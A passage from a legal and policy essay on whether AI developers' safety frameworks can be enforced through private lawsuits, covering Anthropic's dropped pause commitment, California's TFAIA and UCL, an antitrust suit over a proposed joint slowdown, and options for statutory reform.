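Karnofsky's account supports part of the case against private suits. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable or safeguards more adequate, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He expects honest risk reports to be easier to write without such severe consequences. The prospect of a large damages award could create the same pressure, especially if a developer's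 own risk assessment became the main evidence against it.

But Anthropic weakened its promise when only the attorney general could sue for breaking a framework. Competition was enough to cause the change, and no private plaintiff appears to have been involved. Keeping frameworks out of private lawsuits therefore wouldn't guarantee that developers write ambitious ones.

The lost promise would also have been hard to enforce. Anthropic originally wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A footnote in later versions let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without similar ones. Williams and Freund conclude that it's better to be honest about such limits than to keep a commitment the company won't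 follow. They suggest that Anthropic could instead commit to minimum staffing for its safety goals, which would be a modest promise but easy for a court to check.

Anthropic made a different change in December 2025 that looks more like a response to law. It published a compliance framework for the TFAIA, separate from its voluntary policy, and praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". With two documents, a developer can put what it is sure of doing in the binding one and its ambitions in the other. A plaintiff could still use the voluntary policy as evidence of negligence or as a statement to investors. She would find it harder to treat a breach of that policy as an unlawful practice under the UCL, because she would first have to persuade a judge that the policy was also a framework under the TFAIA.

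### The antitrust suit over slowing down together

If developers can't risk making a promise alone, they could make it together, but doing so can expose them to antitrust suits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued all four companies in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers claim that the companies made an illegal deal that will reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

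The main federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned before the suit that a formal joint pause could fall into that category. Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not count safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected the defense.

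The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it isn't enough that competitors acted alike, and four executives who endorse the same essay may simply share an opinion. The subscribers would also have to show that slower progress cost them money, which is hard for models that don't exist yet. No court appears to have ruled on the case.

A framework that binds only the company that wrote it carries little antitrust risk, because a company can't conspire with itself. The risk rises when a promise depends on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy contains several commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other developers are taking similar precautions, and a lawyer could reasonably worry that a plaintiff would call them an invitation to make a deal. Felstead points out that the features needed to make a joint pause work, such as verification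 and consequences for cheating, would also help prove an agreement. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the plaintiffs' loss, so its lawyers may advise against a joint promise even if they think it would probably survive in court.

Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a legal requirement isn't a conspiracy. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

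### Four ways to change the statutes

Legislators who want fewer private suits could bar plaintiffs from using a violation of the statute as the basis for a claim under another law, as California did in its Consumer Privacy Act. In the example case, the hospital would lose its UCL claim based on the TFAIA and probably its argument for negligence per se. It could still sue for negligence and show the jury the framework, so its chance of recovering the $40 million would hardly change. The subscriber's claim over a false statement and the investor's federal claim would also survive. The clause's main effect would be to deprive the hospital of its best way to get a court order about weekend staffing.

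A defense for audited compliance would change more. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a similar defense to claims that their poor security caused a data breach. The example developer couldn't use such a defense, because it broke its own promise and a competent auditor would have noticed the empty desk. But if it had promised only weekday monitoring and provided it, the defense could leave the hospital with no compensation.

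Ohio recognizes standards written by outside bodies, whereas a developer writes its own framework. An audit defense would therefore reward a company for promising little, unless the auditor also judged whether the promises were adequate. A safer version would be a presumption of reasonable care that the hospital could rebut.

Legislators could help victims by providing that a developer that breaks its framework is presumed negligent, however small the harm. The hospital would no longer have to argue that a law on catastrophes protects it from a $40 million attack, but it would still have to prove causation and a compensable loss. In the invented numbers above, the presumption would raise the cost of breaking a promise without raising the cost of making none, giving developers another reason to promise less.

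An express private right of action could help the hospital most, depending on what the statute let it recover. If the statute covered financial losses, the hospital could recover its losses from canceled operations without proving damage to its servers. But if the statute also gave every subscriber a fixed $100, the 300,000 subscribers in California could together claim $30 million, although each had overpaid by about $24.

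Illinois has had this problem with its biometric privacy law, which lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that the company could be liable for every scan of an employee's fingerprint, and White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited the law to one award per person. A right to sue over frameworks could avoid the problem by letting only people with actual losses sue, and only for the amount they lost.

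None of these changes would stop a developer from deleting a promise. ARI wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum safety standards, so that fewer protections would depend on promises a developer could delete. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For example, a rule requiring human monitors at weekends might be outdated within a few years if automatic systems became better at catching dangerous agents. A general duty of reasonable care, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, would adapt more easily, and it would apply even if the developer had promised nothing.
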